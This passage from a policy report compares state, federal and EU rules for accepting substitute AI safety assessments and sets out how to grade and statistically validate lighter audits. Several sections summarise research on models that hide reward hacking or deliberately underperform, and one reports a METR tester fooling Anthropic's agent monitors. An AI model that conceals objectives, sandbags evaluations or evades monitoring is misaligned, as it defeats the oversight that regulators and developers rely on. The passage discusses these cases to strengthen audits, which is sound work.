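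The audit condition removes much of this flexibility. The document must *require* audits, and voluntary guidance doesn't require anything in the ordinary sense. The agency could read "require" conditionally, so that a developer that opts into the guidance must accept its audits. Unless it does, the mention of guidance in the Illinois clause has almost no effect.

### What the developer gains and risks

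Once the agency has accepted a federal rule, a developer that wants to rely on it must declare this to the agency. Illinois then treats the developer as complying with the Act "to the extent that" it meets the federal standard, an arrangement known as deemed compliance. If the developer fails to meet the federal standard, it violates the Illinois Act. The developer can later withdraw the declaration and return to the state's own rules.

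The phrase "to the extent that" is likely to cause trouble. Illinois requires large developers to run an anonymous channel through which employees can raise safety concerns. Suppose a federal rule covers incidents, risk assessment and audits but does not address such channels. The phrase could mean that a developer that meets the whole federal rule complies with the whole Illinois Act and can close its channel, or that it has satisfied only the state duties that have a federal counterpart. Morrison Foerster's *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws* takes roughly the second view, and lists frameworks, audits and incident reports as the duties that federal compliance can satisfy. That reading seems more sensible, but under the statute's wording the "extent" depends on how far the developer follows the federal rule, not on how much of the Illinois Act the federal rule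 covers.

The strongest part of the clause is that it treats a federal breach as a state breach. The Illinois attorney general can act on the breach, so a developer can't avoid enforcement by relying on a federal rule that no federal agency enforces. The effect is largest for guidance, because a developer that declares it is relying on a voluntary federal standard becomes legally bound by it in Illinois.

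The penalty for breaching a federal standard is less certain. The Act allows fines of up to $1 million for a large developer's first violation and $3 million for each later one, but only for listed failures such as skipping the audit, not reporting an incident or breaking its own framework. Breaching a federal standard is not on the list, so the attorney general would presumably have to show that the same conduct was also a listed failure.

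If an accepted federal rule stops meeting the conditions, perhaps because Congress removes its audit requirement, the agency must update its website. The Act has no provision for developers that have already made a declaration based on that rule. Under a literal reading, they are still deemed compliant until they withdraw the declaration, which they would have little reason to do.

### California and New York

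The California Legislature's *SB 53* and the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, which amended New York's RAISE Act, have the same structure as Illinois's law but fewer conditions. Under both, the federal document must have reporting requirements "substantially equivalent to, or stricter than" the state's and be "intended to assess, detect, or mitigate the catastrophic risk". Neither includes Illinois's phrase about equivalent ways.

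Neither state's law requires audits, so neither makes them a condition for accepting a federal rule in place of its own requirements. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a report from the Washington think tank CSIS, recounts that lawmakers in both states included mandatory outside evaluation in their bills but removed it before the final version.

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
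| Power to accept a federal document | May, by regulation | May, by regulation | Must, by listing it on a website |
| Reporting deadline the document must match | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Purpose of the document | To address catastrophic risk | To address catastrophic risk | To address it in equivalent ways |
| Audits in the document | Not needed | Not needed | Equivalent or stricter |
| Duties that federal compliance can satisfy | Incident reporting | Incident reporting | The Act, "to the extent that" the developer meets the federal standard |
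| Copies of federal reports to the state | Not needed | Needed, at the same time | Not needed |
| If the document stops qualifying | The state must revoke its acceptance, which ends deemed compliance | The state must revoke its acceptance, which ends deemed compliance | The agency must update its website |

A weak test of purpose is easier to accept in California and New York, where it affects only incident reporting. In California, a developer that meets an accepted federal standard has complied with "this section", which covers incident reporting, and New York's clause is limited to "subdivision three", which covers the same subject. The developer still owes the state its framework and transparency reports. In Illinois, the same test helps decide whether a developer can also skip the state's framework and audit rules, although the audit condition makes up for some of the test's weakness.

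If a federal rule gave companies ten days to report an incident, a developer could rely on it in California, where the deadline is longer, but would still have to report to New York and Illinois within 72 hours. New York's requirement to send copies seems better than Illinois's concession, because it keeps the state informed and takes the developer almost no effort.

Illinois's law says the agency "must" list a federal document, so if none meets all four conditions, the agency has a duty it cannot lawfully fulfill. As of September 2026, Morrison Foerster still described the states' choice of federal documents as a future step.

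The firm also says these clauses can help protect a state law from being displaced by federal law. Courts sometimes find that a federal law displaces a state law even though Congress did not say so, but they are less likely to do so when the state law makes room for federal rules. This could tempt a state agency to accept a weak federal rule to protect the rest of its statute. The conditions reduce that risk somewhat, and more so in Illinois.

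### The bill that would have accepted a promise

Another Illinois bill, SB 3444, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act*, offered developers a much larger benefit. It would have protected a developer from liability if its model caused or materially enabled 100 or more deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage, through a weapon of mass destruction or crimes committed without human intervention. To qualify, the developer had to publish a safety protocol, follow it before release, and publish a report on the model, and it must not have caused the harm intentionally or recklessly.

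The bill offered two substitutes for those steps to developers with a protocol "substantially similar" to what it described. A developer would count as having complied if it agreed to be bound by the safety requirements adopted under Article 56 of the EU's AI Act, which provides for the code of practice. It would also count as having complied if it signed an agreement with a federal agency that gave the agency access to its models for research and evaluation, supported evaluations of risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, and let the government release information about evaluations of models already on the market.

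Both of these substitutes are promises. A developer that signed a testing agreement could have kept its protection even if its model did badly in the tests or was never tested. The ordinary route required the developer to follow its protocol, but the substitute routes apparently required it only to have written one. The bill also had no equivalent of Section 17's rule that breaking the substitute's terms breaks state law. CSIS reports that CAISI had testing agreements with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI by mid-2026, so the federal route might have been open to most leading American developers immediately.

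SB 3444 would also have accepted compliance with another state's substantially similar framework and exempted models that resembled ones already evaluated. People harmed by a model would have lost their claims because of an agreement whose results they might never see, so the bill was riskiest where it accepted the weakest substitutes.

In April 2026, OpenAI backed SB 3444 and Anthropic opposed it (Fortune, 2026). By mid-May, according to Capitol Fax's *It's just a bill* (2026), OpenAI had disavowed the bill's liability provision, and both companies had endorsed SB 315, which became the Safety Measures Act. The Senate sent SB 3444 back to its Assignments Committee on May 22, 2026 (Illinois General Assembly, *SB3444*).

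### The European routes

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. The Act as adopted in 2024 lets a developer show that it has done so in any of four ways, and the burden of proof differs among them.

Developers have the least to prove when they follow harmonised standards, which are technical standards that European standards bodies write at the European Commission's request. Under Article 40, the law presumes that a developer that follows one complies with the Act, "to the extent that those standards cover" the obligations. A regulator that disagrees has to rebut the presumption. Here "to the extent" depends on what the standard covers, which settles the question that Illinois left open. If a standard covers cyber risk but omits loss of control, the developer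 still has to prove that it complies on loss of control.

Article 41 lets the Commission write "common specifications" if the standards bodies refuse to write standards, miss their deadline or produce inadequate ones. Following these specifications brings the same presumption of conformity. A developer that doesn't follow them must justify that its technical solutions comply "to a level at least equivalent thereto". This requirement is the closest the AI Act comes to the workplace and aviation tests.

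The third way is a code of practice. Article 55 lets developers rely on an approved code to demonstrate compliance until a harmonised standard is published. The code doesn't carry the legal presumption of compliance that a standard does, but signing it makes dealing with the Commission much easier.

A company that uses neither a code nor a standard must "demonstrate alternative adequate means of compliance" for the Commission to assess. Kodama and Chen (2026), in *Frontier AI safety regulations*, a guide for staff at AI companies, cite Meta as a company that declined to sign the code. The Commission's guidelines, which they quote, suggest that such a company compare its own measures with those in the code, in a gap analysis. The guidelines also say that it may face more requests for information, and for access to evaluate its models, because the Commission's AI Office will understand less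 about how it complies.

"Adequate" is a looser standard than "at least equivalent". A developer using alternative means has to satisfy the Act's obligations, and in principle can do so without matching the code. But the obligations are broad and the code is specific, so a gap analysis is likely to make the code the standard in practice. That need not be unfair. A list of gaps, each with an explanation, is similar to what let the FDA accept some European shellfish controls after the Commission had fixed the gaps in them.

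A gap analysis for Model B would list the audit's length, its limited access and its failure to cover loss of control. It would also list harmful manipulation, which Kodama and Chen name among the code's risks and which even the full evaluation in the invented law leaves out. The Commission could ask the developer about each gap separately, which would be more useful to both sides than arguing over whether the audit as a whole is "adequate".

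The Commission's first request for standards, in 2023, covered high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring, but not general-purpose models. In November 2025 it proposed postponing the rules for high-risk systems because the standards were late. The duties on general-purpose models had applied since August 2025, with enforcement due to begin in August 2026. In practice, developers of these models therefore had to choose between the code and alternative means when Kodama and Chen wrote their guide in January 2026. None of the four routes gives automatic credit for another government's approval. A developer could use an American test result to support its case in Brussels, but only as evidence.

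### Would the federal testing framework qualify in Illinois?

The most obvious candidate for a federal substitute is the testing framework in the Trump administration's June 2026 executive order. CSIS describes it as voluntary, with participating companies giving the federal government access to their models up to 30 days before release. In November 2026 The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release information on the framework, so anyone comparing it with Section 17 has to work from its outline.

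As outlined, the framework fails the reporting condition. Early access helps the government find problems before a model's public release, but the outline doesn't require a company to report what goes wrong after release or during its own internal use. To meet the condition, the unpublished terms would have to include such a duty, with a deadline of around 72 hours. Illinois might try to pair the framework with a separate federal reporting rule, but Section 17 seems to rule this out because it describes a single law, regulation or guidance document that meets every condition.

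The concession about where reports go presents no difficulty, since the framework need not involve Illinois at all.

The federal framework may or may not meet the purpose condition. CSIS traces the order to Anthropic's restricted release of its Mythos model in April 2026, after the model reportedly found thousands of software vulnerabilities on its own. The framework therefore surely aims to assess at least one catastrophic risk, but it is less clear whether its methods are equivalent to Illinois's. Illinois relies mostly on companies' own assessments and on publication, whereas federal testers would examine the model themselves. They might well discover more than an Illinois auditor would, but a strict agency could still reject the framework because its methods differ. If the testers look only at hacking, the framework would not cover weapons or loss of control, and Illinois would be right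 to reject it.

The framework almost certainly fails the audit condition. Government testers are independent of the company, but they test a model, while Illinois requires someone to check the company's risk assessments and incident reporting. The framework also doesn't require companies to take part, though participation may be less voluntary than it looks. On June 12 the government issued an export control directive that, according to CSIS, barred people who are not US citizens from using Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, and an October 2026 analysis in Lawfare called the resulting system a de facto licensing regime. But even if the government pressures companies to hand over models for testing, that testing is not an audit of the company.

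"Up to 30 days" is a maximum, so a company that gave the government three days might also count as taking part. Thirty days is about 21 working days, just over the minimum that the EU's code recommends. Without the terms, it is also unclear from the published outline whether testers can use a version of the model that does not refuse requests, whether they must cover any particular risk, whether a bad result delays release, or whether a company has any duties once the model is on sale.

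The secrecy would be a problem for Illinois even if the hidden terms were excellent. A developer that declares reliance on a federal standard becomes legally bound by it in Illinois, but the attorney general can't enforce terms that the federal government won't disclose. Outsiders also couldn't check the agency's comparison. The agency should list only federal documents that it can publish, and until one qualifies, developers should plan to meet Illinois's own rules.

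## Comparing what a lighter audit covers with what the full one covers

An authority with a legal test for substitutes still has to compare the two assessments, and their length is a poor guide. Model B's three-week audit is about a seventh as long as the full evaluation, but on some questions it gives nearly as much assurance as the longer one would, and on others it gives none.

### The four AI Assurance Levels

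Brundage and colleagues propose the most detailed scheme for grading AI audits, with four AI Assurance Levels. At the lowest level, auditors rely on the company's own statements for most things. At each higher level, they have more time and access, and they verify more of what the company tells them.

| | Level 1: limited | Level 2: moderate | Level 3: high | Level 4: very high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
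| Length | A few weeks to a few months | Months at least | Several years | Continuous |
| Access to models | Several versions through an API, with the option of switching off filters | Some of the internals, with every protection removable; samples of training logs | All internals of all models | The same, plus tamper-evident records across the company's computers |
| Access to the company | Organisation chart, written statements, a few key staff | Decision records, past incidents, staff in several departments | Any system, process or decision | The same, plus short-notice inspections by several teams |
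| Main methods | Auditors' own ability tests, some red-teaming | Rerunning a sample of the company's tests, extensive red-teaming, checks for deliberate underperformance | Constant automated monitoring, review of big decisions as they happen | Checks on the hardware, attacks on the verification system itself |
| Can catch | Abilities that standard tests bring out, glaring gaps in documents, basic safeguard failures | Carelessness, cherry-picked results, gaps between policy and practice in the areas sampled | Most concealment, large undisclosed training runs | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs |
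| Can miss | Abilities that need skilled elicitation, undisclosed systems, any intentional concealment | Problems outside the sample, long-running concealment | Very sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of |
| Estimated cost | $300,000 to $600,000 | $1 million or more | Several million dollars a year | Several million dollars a year |
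| Expected readiness | Already in use | Early to mid-2026 | Perhaps early 2027 | Perhaps late 2027 |

The costs are rough estimates, and the dates for levels 3 and 4 assumed that heavy investment would start soon. Brundage and colleagues want every frontier developer to reach at least level 1 and the leading companies to reach level 2 soon. They concede that some other industries would not call a level 1 engagement an audit.

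Model B's audit was as long as a level 1 audit but gave auditors less access. Level 1 auditors can query several versions of the model, read its written-out reasoning and turn off the filters that block certain requests, while Model B's auditors had an interface like the public one. The law's full evaluation takes five months and gives auditors deep access, which makes it roughly level 2. Auditors at that level still assume that the company is not actively deceiving them, so even the full evaluation could not rule out fraud, and the authority should not reject a substitute merely because it cannot do so either.

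Work at something like level 2 has appeared roughly on schedule since January 2026, but each project dealt with one kind of risk. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covers a pilot on the danger from AI agents that companies use internally, with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI taking part. The pilot's window was one month, which is typical of level 1, but it examined internal use of AI, which level 1 barely covers. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is closer to level 2. According to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, METR worked for about 11 weeks with internal data and staff interviews. An authority that wants level 2 assurance on four risks has no example yet that covers all four.

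Anthropic's newest arrangement with METR has some features of level 3. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports that the six have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessment staff. Level 3 also requires that auditors can examine anything and that someone other than the company pays them. METR largely meets the payment condition, since it depends on donations, although AI companies give it free use of their models. The consultancy Accenture does not meet it. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay Accenture directly and that the two already run a joint business group. The same article notes that companies keep considerable control over what outsiders see and which risks those outsiders investigate. METR and Accenture are both called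 "embedded" evaluators, so an authority can infer little about the level from that label.

### Why a lower tier makes a different claim

Accountants have offered two kinds of assurance on financial statements for decades. An audit gives *reasonable assurance*. The accountants gather their own evidence by asking banks to confirm balances, watching staff count the stock and testing whether the company's controls work. They then give a positive opinion that the statements present the company's finances fairly. A review gives *limited assurance*. The accountants mostly question managers and look for odd figures, then give a negative conclusion that nothing has come to their attention that makes them think the statements are materially wrong.

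American listed companies need a review in each of the first three quarters and an audit at the end of the year. The three reviews don't count as most of an audit, because an accountant who keeps asking the managers about a bank account but never contacts the bank is unlikely to discover that the account is empty.

The sample conclusions that Brundage and colleagues wrote for their levels take the same two forms. At level 1, the auditors "found no evidence that the system can reliably assist with novel cyberattacks", which would be true even if they had hardly looked. At level 2, they "independently reproduced the company's internal capability evaluations", which they could truthfully say only after running those evaluations themselves. A developer that restates the level 1 conclusion as "the model cannot assist with novel cyberattacks" is claiming reasonable assurance from evidence that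 supports only limited assurance.

Common Criteria, an international standard for testing the security of products such as firewalls, operating systems and smart cards, has seven assurance levels. At level 1, evaluators test the product against its specification. By level 4 they also inspect part of the source code, and at level 7 they check formal mathematical descriptions of the design. At level 2 they look for weaknesses that an attacker with "basic" skill and resources could exploit, while at levels 6 and 7 they look for those that require "high" skill and resources. A level 2 certificate therefore gives no assurance against a strong attacker.

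About 30 countries recognise each other's Common Criteria certificates, but in general only up to level 2. The limit was level 4 until they revised the agreement in 2014. If a German laboratory evaluates a product at level 5, Canada recognises only the parts of the work that belong to level 2. Evaluations can count up to level 4 if they follow a profile, which is a list of requirements and tests the countries have agreed for that type of product. Some European countries recognise more of each other's evaluations. An AI authority could similarly accept foreign results on standard ability tests, accept more where the two sides have agreed the method in advance, and leave the rest to evaluators it supervises.

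Even a high assurance level is worth little if the evaluation covers the wrong threats. Under Common Criteria, the maker states which threats its product should withstand, and the evaluators test against that statement. Windows 2000 received a level 4 certificate in 2002 under a profile that assumed well-managed users who were not hostile, so the certificate, though accurate, was not much use to anyone worried about determined attackers on the internet.

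### Building the comparison

The authority should start by listing the claims that the full evaluation must support, each written as a sentence that could turn out to be false rather than as a topic such as "loss of control". Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) is a useful example. Its section on misalignment, meaning AI systems that pursue aims their developers did not intend, rests on eight numbered claims, including that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities and that Anthropic has thought of the relevant threats. The claim that safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe has separate parts for reversible and irreversible harm, and for use inside and outside the company. An auditor could support one part of a claim without having evidence on another.

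Beside each claim, the authority writes down the evidence it needs: which version of the model, what kind of tester, how long and with what access. It then looks for that evidence in the lighter audit's working records, since a summary may describe a day of testing and a month of testing in the same words. Each claim gets one of three marks:

- **Equal** if the audit was at least as likely as the full evaluation to expose a failure.
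- **Weaker** if the audit could have exposed a failure but was less likely to.
- **Absent** if nothing the auditors did could have exposed one.

Suppose Model B's auditors spent most of their three weeks on automated tests, tried a set of published jailbreaks, and had experts attack the filters for two days. A shortened table might look like this:

| Claim | Evidence needed | What the developer can show | Mark |
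|---|---|---|---|
| Published jailbreaks do not get past the product's filters | Attempts on the product as the public will use it | The same attempts, through a similar interface | Equal |
| Skilled attackers do not get past the filters even with weeks to try | Several weeks of expert attacks | Two days of expert attacks | Weaker |
| The model cannot break into well-defended computer systems | Agent tests and expert red-teaming on a version that does not refuse | Automated hacking tasks on a version that does | Weaker |
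| The model does not give a novice substantial help towards a biological weapon | Expert red-teaming and an uplift study on a version that does not refuse | Automated biology questions to a version that does | Weaker |
| The model does not hide its abilities from testers | Extra training and access to internals | Nothing | Absent |
| Staff would notice and stop an AI agent that misbehaved inside the company | Attacks on the monitoring system, records of past alerts, interviews | Nothing | Absent |
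| Staff follow the company's rules for protecting the weights | Access records, attempted break-ins | The written rules | Absent |
| The model that the auditors tested is the one going on sale | Comparison of the two models' outputs | The developer's statement | Absent |

The two audits are equal in the first row because real attackers will use the same kind of interface as the auditors, so deeper access would add little. The developer should get full credit for this part, and an authority that rejected the whole audit because it lasted only three weeks would be asking for the same work twice.

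If a mark is hard to choose, the claim probably combines two claims. For example, the written security rules are good evidence that the company has rules, but they don't show whether staff follow them. An authority that merged the two into "the company protects its weights" might mark the claim "weaker", which would hide the fact that nobody has checked what staff do.

The authority has to judge each row separately, because strong evidence about jailbreaks doesn't show that the weights are safe. Model B's one equal, three weaker and four absent marks therefore can't be combined into a score. For a row marked "weaker", the missed-failure rate from past results may show how much weaker the evidence is. For a row marked "absent", there is nothing to compare, so the developer must either produce the evidence or do without the finding.

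A developer can often fix the gaps in individual rows. If Model B's auditors went back for two weeks with a version that does not refuse, their audit might match the full evaluation in the cyber row. The biology row would also improve, though it would still lack an uplift study. The row on hidden abilities is different because it's doubtful that even the full evaluation supports that claim well.

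### Whether deeper access changes the conclusions

The evidence is thin, but it mostly suggests that auditors with deeper access usually do more than confirm what others have found from outside. This weakens a developer's possible objection that the table exaggerates the gap.

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a model to exploit errors in the automated graders that AI companies use in training, and to conceal that it was doing so. They asked four teams to find out what was wrong with it. The three teams with access to the model's weights and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only query the model, failed. Because only one team had such limited access, its failure might be due to skill or luck instead. The experiment also doesn't show whether the weights or the data mattered more.

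In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) studied models that deliberately underperform on tests. One group prepared five models, some of which underperformed under certain conditions, and another group tried to identify them. Questioning the models from outside didn't work, because the underperformers imitated weaker models too well. Examining the models' internals was more promising but still unreliable. Giving the models a little extra training on the task brought out the hidden ability, but it also raised the scores of some honest models. An auditor may therefore need to be able to retrain a model even to confirm that a result is the best it can do, and a public interface like Model B's would not allow that.

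Researchers deliberately put faults in these models, and ordinary commercial models may not have them. The evidence from real companies is less controlled but closer to what an authority will face. Much of it concerns Anthropic's risk reports, which have a public version and a fuller internal one.

For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) of METR read the internal version of the report. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public led them to think that its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. They worked from the internal report alone and called their review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could have vetoed the review, although it redacted nothing. Since reading a fuller document was enough to lower the reviewers' opinion, an auditor who sees only the public version, or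 only the product, has good reason to be cautious about the monitoring.

After seeing the extra material, they still agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe was low, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause one, and much less because of the safeguards. Their view of the monitoring matters more for later models, because Anthropic would depend on the monitoring if a model were more capable.

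*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes how the public and private versions also differed on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. The public version put the speed-up at less than a factor of two. In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. The company thought this was more likely too high than too low, but found it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators. The difference is small, but it could change the decision of an authority that had set its limit at two. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agrees that catastrophic risk was low, but finds it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

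Deeper access can also make a finding more precise, rather than simply better or worse. The METR employee who attacked Anthropic's agent monitoring disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort. But METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) adds that the monitors would have caught the attack almost immediately if they had also covered the employee's notes and brainstorming. METR also concluded that the same attack would be very hard for current models to carry out. Someone testing the product from outside would not have learned either of these things.

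Companies also miss some failures themselves. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security commentary, notes that Anthropic disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in its classifiers, the filters that screen for dangerous requests. The gap affected its assessment of chemical and biological risk. A level 1 auditor who accepted the company's account of its filters without checking it would have repeated the mistake, because the staff who gave that account believed it. A level 2 auditor might have found the gap, but only by sampling the right filter.

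All of this evidence has a slant, because METR produced most of it, and an organisation that examines AI companies has reason to think close examination is worthwhile. Anthropic also chose to let METR in, and companies with more to hide may not. Anthropic's own view lends some support. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reprints a post by Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, who wrote that reviewers form a clearer picture the more access they have. Access doesn't guarantee agreement, though. METR reported that much of the evidence on research speed had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers on both sides remained quite uncertain.

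Even when an auditor had deep access, the authority may not see the evidence that came from it. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative about research speed. McCandlish accepted that this makes the work harder to check, but argued that the details would help competitors go faster. That may be a good reason to withhold them from the public, but it is a poor one for withholding them from the body that decides whether to accept the audit. If the authority can't get an unredacted copy, it should at least ask for a table like the one METR published, showing which important evidence the auditor could and could not discuss. The authority should record any claim whose evidence it hasn't seen as resting on trust in the auditor.

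### When the stakes look low

Brundage and colleagues reasonably argue for cheaper audits where mistakes would do little damage. Going from level 1 to level 2 could at least double the cost, and it takes up the time of specialists who could be examining something more dangerous.

Someone has to choose the level before the audit, when the size of the risk is still partly a guess. A level 1 audit will not correct a bad guess about abilities that only skilled elicitation brings out, because it misses those abilities. The AI Security Institute's old arrangement, in which a worrying result from light testing triggered deeper testing, had the same weakness.

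The developer often makes the first guess, and developers have published little to show that they guess well. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) scored the safety policies of 12 companies against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Most companies scored near zero on commitments to look for risks nobody had identified yet, and none reached 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate. The scores cover only written commitments, and some companies may do more in practice. But a company that has not decided how much risk is too much can hardly show that its model's risk is below that level.

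An authority can learn some things about the stakes without an audit, such as how many people will use the model, whether the developer will publish the weights, which tools the model can operate, and whether the company uses it as an agent in its own research. A model with a few hundred users and no internet access has fewer ways to cause harm, whatever its abilities. These facts could justify a lower audit level for harms that grow with the number of users or need particular tools, but not for biological weapons, where a single user may be enough to cause the harm.

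For this reason it is better to choose a level for each claim than one level for the whole model. An authority might accept level 1 evidence on whether a chatbot gives out mildly harmful advice but require level 2 evidence on weapons and theft of the model's weights. This would cost less than a full level 2 audit, and the savings would come from the questions where a mistake matters least.

Model B's developer can't use the low-stakes argument in any case. By requiring a full evaluation of every frontier model, lawmakers already decided that the stakes were high enough, and an equivalence finding doesn't let the authority reopen that decision. If the developer believes its model is harmless, it should ask for an exemption, provided the law allows one, and bring stronger evidence than three weeks of testing a version that refuses dangerous requests.

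## Testing whether a pass on the lighter assessment predicts a pass on the full one

For the rows marked "weaker" in a coverage table, the authority needs to know how often models that pass the lighter assessment would fail the full one.

A lighter AI assessment works like medical screening, in which doctors give many people a cheap test and send those with a worrying result for an expensive scan. The cheap test can be fairly crude, as long as few ill people pass it. For the lighter assessment, the equivalent condition is that it passes few systems that would fail the full evaluation.

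### The screening formula

The calculation needs three numbers:

- *b*, the base rate: the share of all models that would fail the full evaluation
- *c*, the catch rate: the share of those failing models that the lighter assessment also fails
- *w*, the wrong-fail rate: the share of the other, sound models that the lighter assessment fails

Models that pass the lighter assessment but would fail the full one make up *b*(1 − *c*) of all models. Models that would pass both make up (1 − *b*)(1 − *w*). So:

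missed-failure rate = *b*(1 − *c*) / [*b*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *b*)(1 − *w*)]

Suppose that 100 out of 1,000 models would fail the full evaluation and the lighter assessment catches 80 of them. It also wrongly fails 45 (5%) of the 900 models that would pass the full evaluation. In all, 875 models pass the lighter assessment, and 20 of those would fail the full evaluation, so the missed-failure rate is 2.3%. If the lighter assessment caught only half of the failing models, the rate would be 50 out of 905, or 5.5%. It would have to catch just over 91% of them to bring the rate below 1%.

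| Lighter assessment | Failing models caught | Sound models wrongly failed | Sent on to a full evaluation, per 1,000 | Missed failures, per 1,000 | Missed-failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passes everything | 0% | 0% | 0 | 100 | 10% |
| Weak | 50% | 5% | 95 | 50 | 5.5% |
| Moderate | 80% | 5% | 125 | 20 | 2.3% |
| Cautious | 95% | 30% | 365 | 5 | 0.8% |

The cautious assessment wrongly fails 270 sound models. These models then pass the full evaluation, so their developers lose only time. But a model that wrongly passes the lighter assessment goes on sale, so an authority should normally prefer the test that errs toward failing models.

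The top row shows how the missed-failure rate can mislead. An audit that passes every model has a missed-failure rate equal to the base rate, so if 1% of models would fail the full evaluation, the audit's missed-failure rate is 1% even though it catches none of them. The authority should ask for the catch rate as well.

It also needs some idea of the base rate, which is probably rising. If 30% of models would fail, the moderate assessment's missed-failure rate goes from 2.3% to 8.3%, even though the assessment is unchanged. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the policy under which the company tests its models for severe risks, reported that even its most advanced models were not yet capable enough to pose such risks in areas like biology and cybersecurity. Sixteen months later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) disclosed preliminary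 evidence that an upcoming model, Astra, might have reached the framework's highest cyber threshold. A model that crosses a threshold can still pass an evaluation if its safeguards are good enough, but it can now also fail because they are inadequate. A missed-failure rate measured in 2025 would therefore be a poor guide to 2026, even for an identical audit.

### Finding enough failing models

To estimate the catch rate, evaluators have to run both assessments on the same models and count how many of those that fail the full one also fail the lighter one. If the true catch rate were only 90%, the chance of catching *n* failing models out of *n* would be 0.9ⁿ, which first drops below 5% at *n* = 29. So it takes 29 failing models and no misses to show, with 95% confidence, that the lighter assessment catches at least 90% of failures. With one miss, it takes 46.

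At a base rate of 10%, finding 29 failing models means putting about 290 models through both assessments, and the full evaluation takes five months for Model B. The 29 also have to be reasonably different from one another, because a test that catches one version of a model will usually catch the next version too. If a sample has only five failing models and the lighter assessment catches them all, that shows only that the catch rate is above 55%. At 55%, the missed-failure rate in the example would be 5%.

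A developer is more likely to offer a clean record. Suppose Model B's developer shows that 12 earlier models passed the three-week audit and that all 12 then passed a full evaluation. If 10% of models would fail the full evaluation, an audit that passed every model would still have a 28% chance of producing this record (0.9¹²).

If a tiered scheme tests a model in depth only after a worrying light result, as in the AI Security Institute's early design, it won't detect failures that the light assessment missed. Medical statisticians call this verification bias. The remedy is to fully evaluate a random sample of the models that passed. If none of *n* such models fails, the share of passing models that would fail the full evaluation is below roughly 3/*n* with 95% confidence (the "rule of three"). Lowering that limit to 1% would take about 300 random checks without a failure. There are too few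 frontier models for that, so random checks can reveal a light assessment that misses many failures but provide little evidence that an assessment is reliable.

Researchers can also build failing models instead of waiting for them. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, argues that a clean result means little without a positive control, a reference model already known to have the dangerous ability. Testers run their procedure on this model and record how often they find the ability. Kaur notes that AI companies routinely build such models but almost never publish how often their tests detect the ability.

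An authority should ask how often the procedure finds harm in acceptable models as well as in the control, because a procedure that usually catches the control might also raise alarms about acceptable models. In one of Kaur's illustrations, a procedure finds harm 90% of the time in a dangerous model and 10% of the time in an acceptable one, so a clean result divides the odds that the model is dangerous by nine. If the figures are 90% and 85%, a clean result divides the odds by only 1.5. Even with both figures, a model someone has made dangerous on purpose may be easier to catch than one that became dangerous in ordinary training.

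### Comparing tasks instead of models

Because few models fail but many tasks are available, testers can give one model the same set of hacking tasks twice, once with the lighter assessment's time and tools and once with the full evaluation's. Each solved task is evidence of a dangerous ability, so if the model solves fewer tasks under the lighter conditions, the lighter assessment makes it look safer than it is.

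The authority has to decide how large a loss it will accept from using the lighter assessment. Drug researchers call this the non-inferiority margin. A new drug that is cheaper or easier to take doesn't have to beat the old one, but the trial must show that it is not worse by more than the margin. Researchers fix the margin in advance because anyone who had seen the results could choose one that they satisfy.

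Suppose the authority sets the margin at 5 percentage points and the testers use 200 tasks. The model solves 120 tasks under the full conditions and 114 under the lighter ones, a loss of 3 points. It solves ten tasks only under the full conditions and four only under the lighter ones, so the results differ on 7% of tasks. If *d* is that share, *l* is the loss and *n* is the number of tasks, the standard error of the loss is √[(*d* − *l*²)/*n*], or about 1.9 points. The upper limit on the loss, with 95% confidence, is *l* plus 1.645 standard errors, or about 6 points. The lighter test therefore does not meet the margin, even though the observed loss is only 3 points. With 800 tasks and the same proportions, the limit would fall to 4.5 points and the test would qualify.

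These calculations treat each task as independent evidence. Test writers often produce many tasks from one template, and a model that solves one of them tends to solve the others. Kaur gives the usual correction, which is to divide the number of tasks by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the number of tasks per template and *ρ* is the correlation between results on tasks from the same template. With ten tasks per template and a correlation of 0.1, 200 tasks count as about 105 independent ones.

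Testers may not need to run the model twice. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026), a study of AI agents in cybersecurity, took completed test runs and applied a lower spending limit to them afterwards, so each model's low-budget and high-budget results came from the same runs. An authority could ask the full evaluators to keep their records and report what they would have concluded after a tenth of the effort. This may slightly underrate the lighter test, because an agent told that its budget is small might spend it differently.

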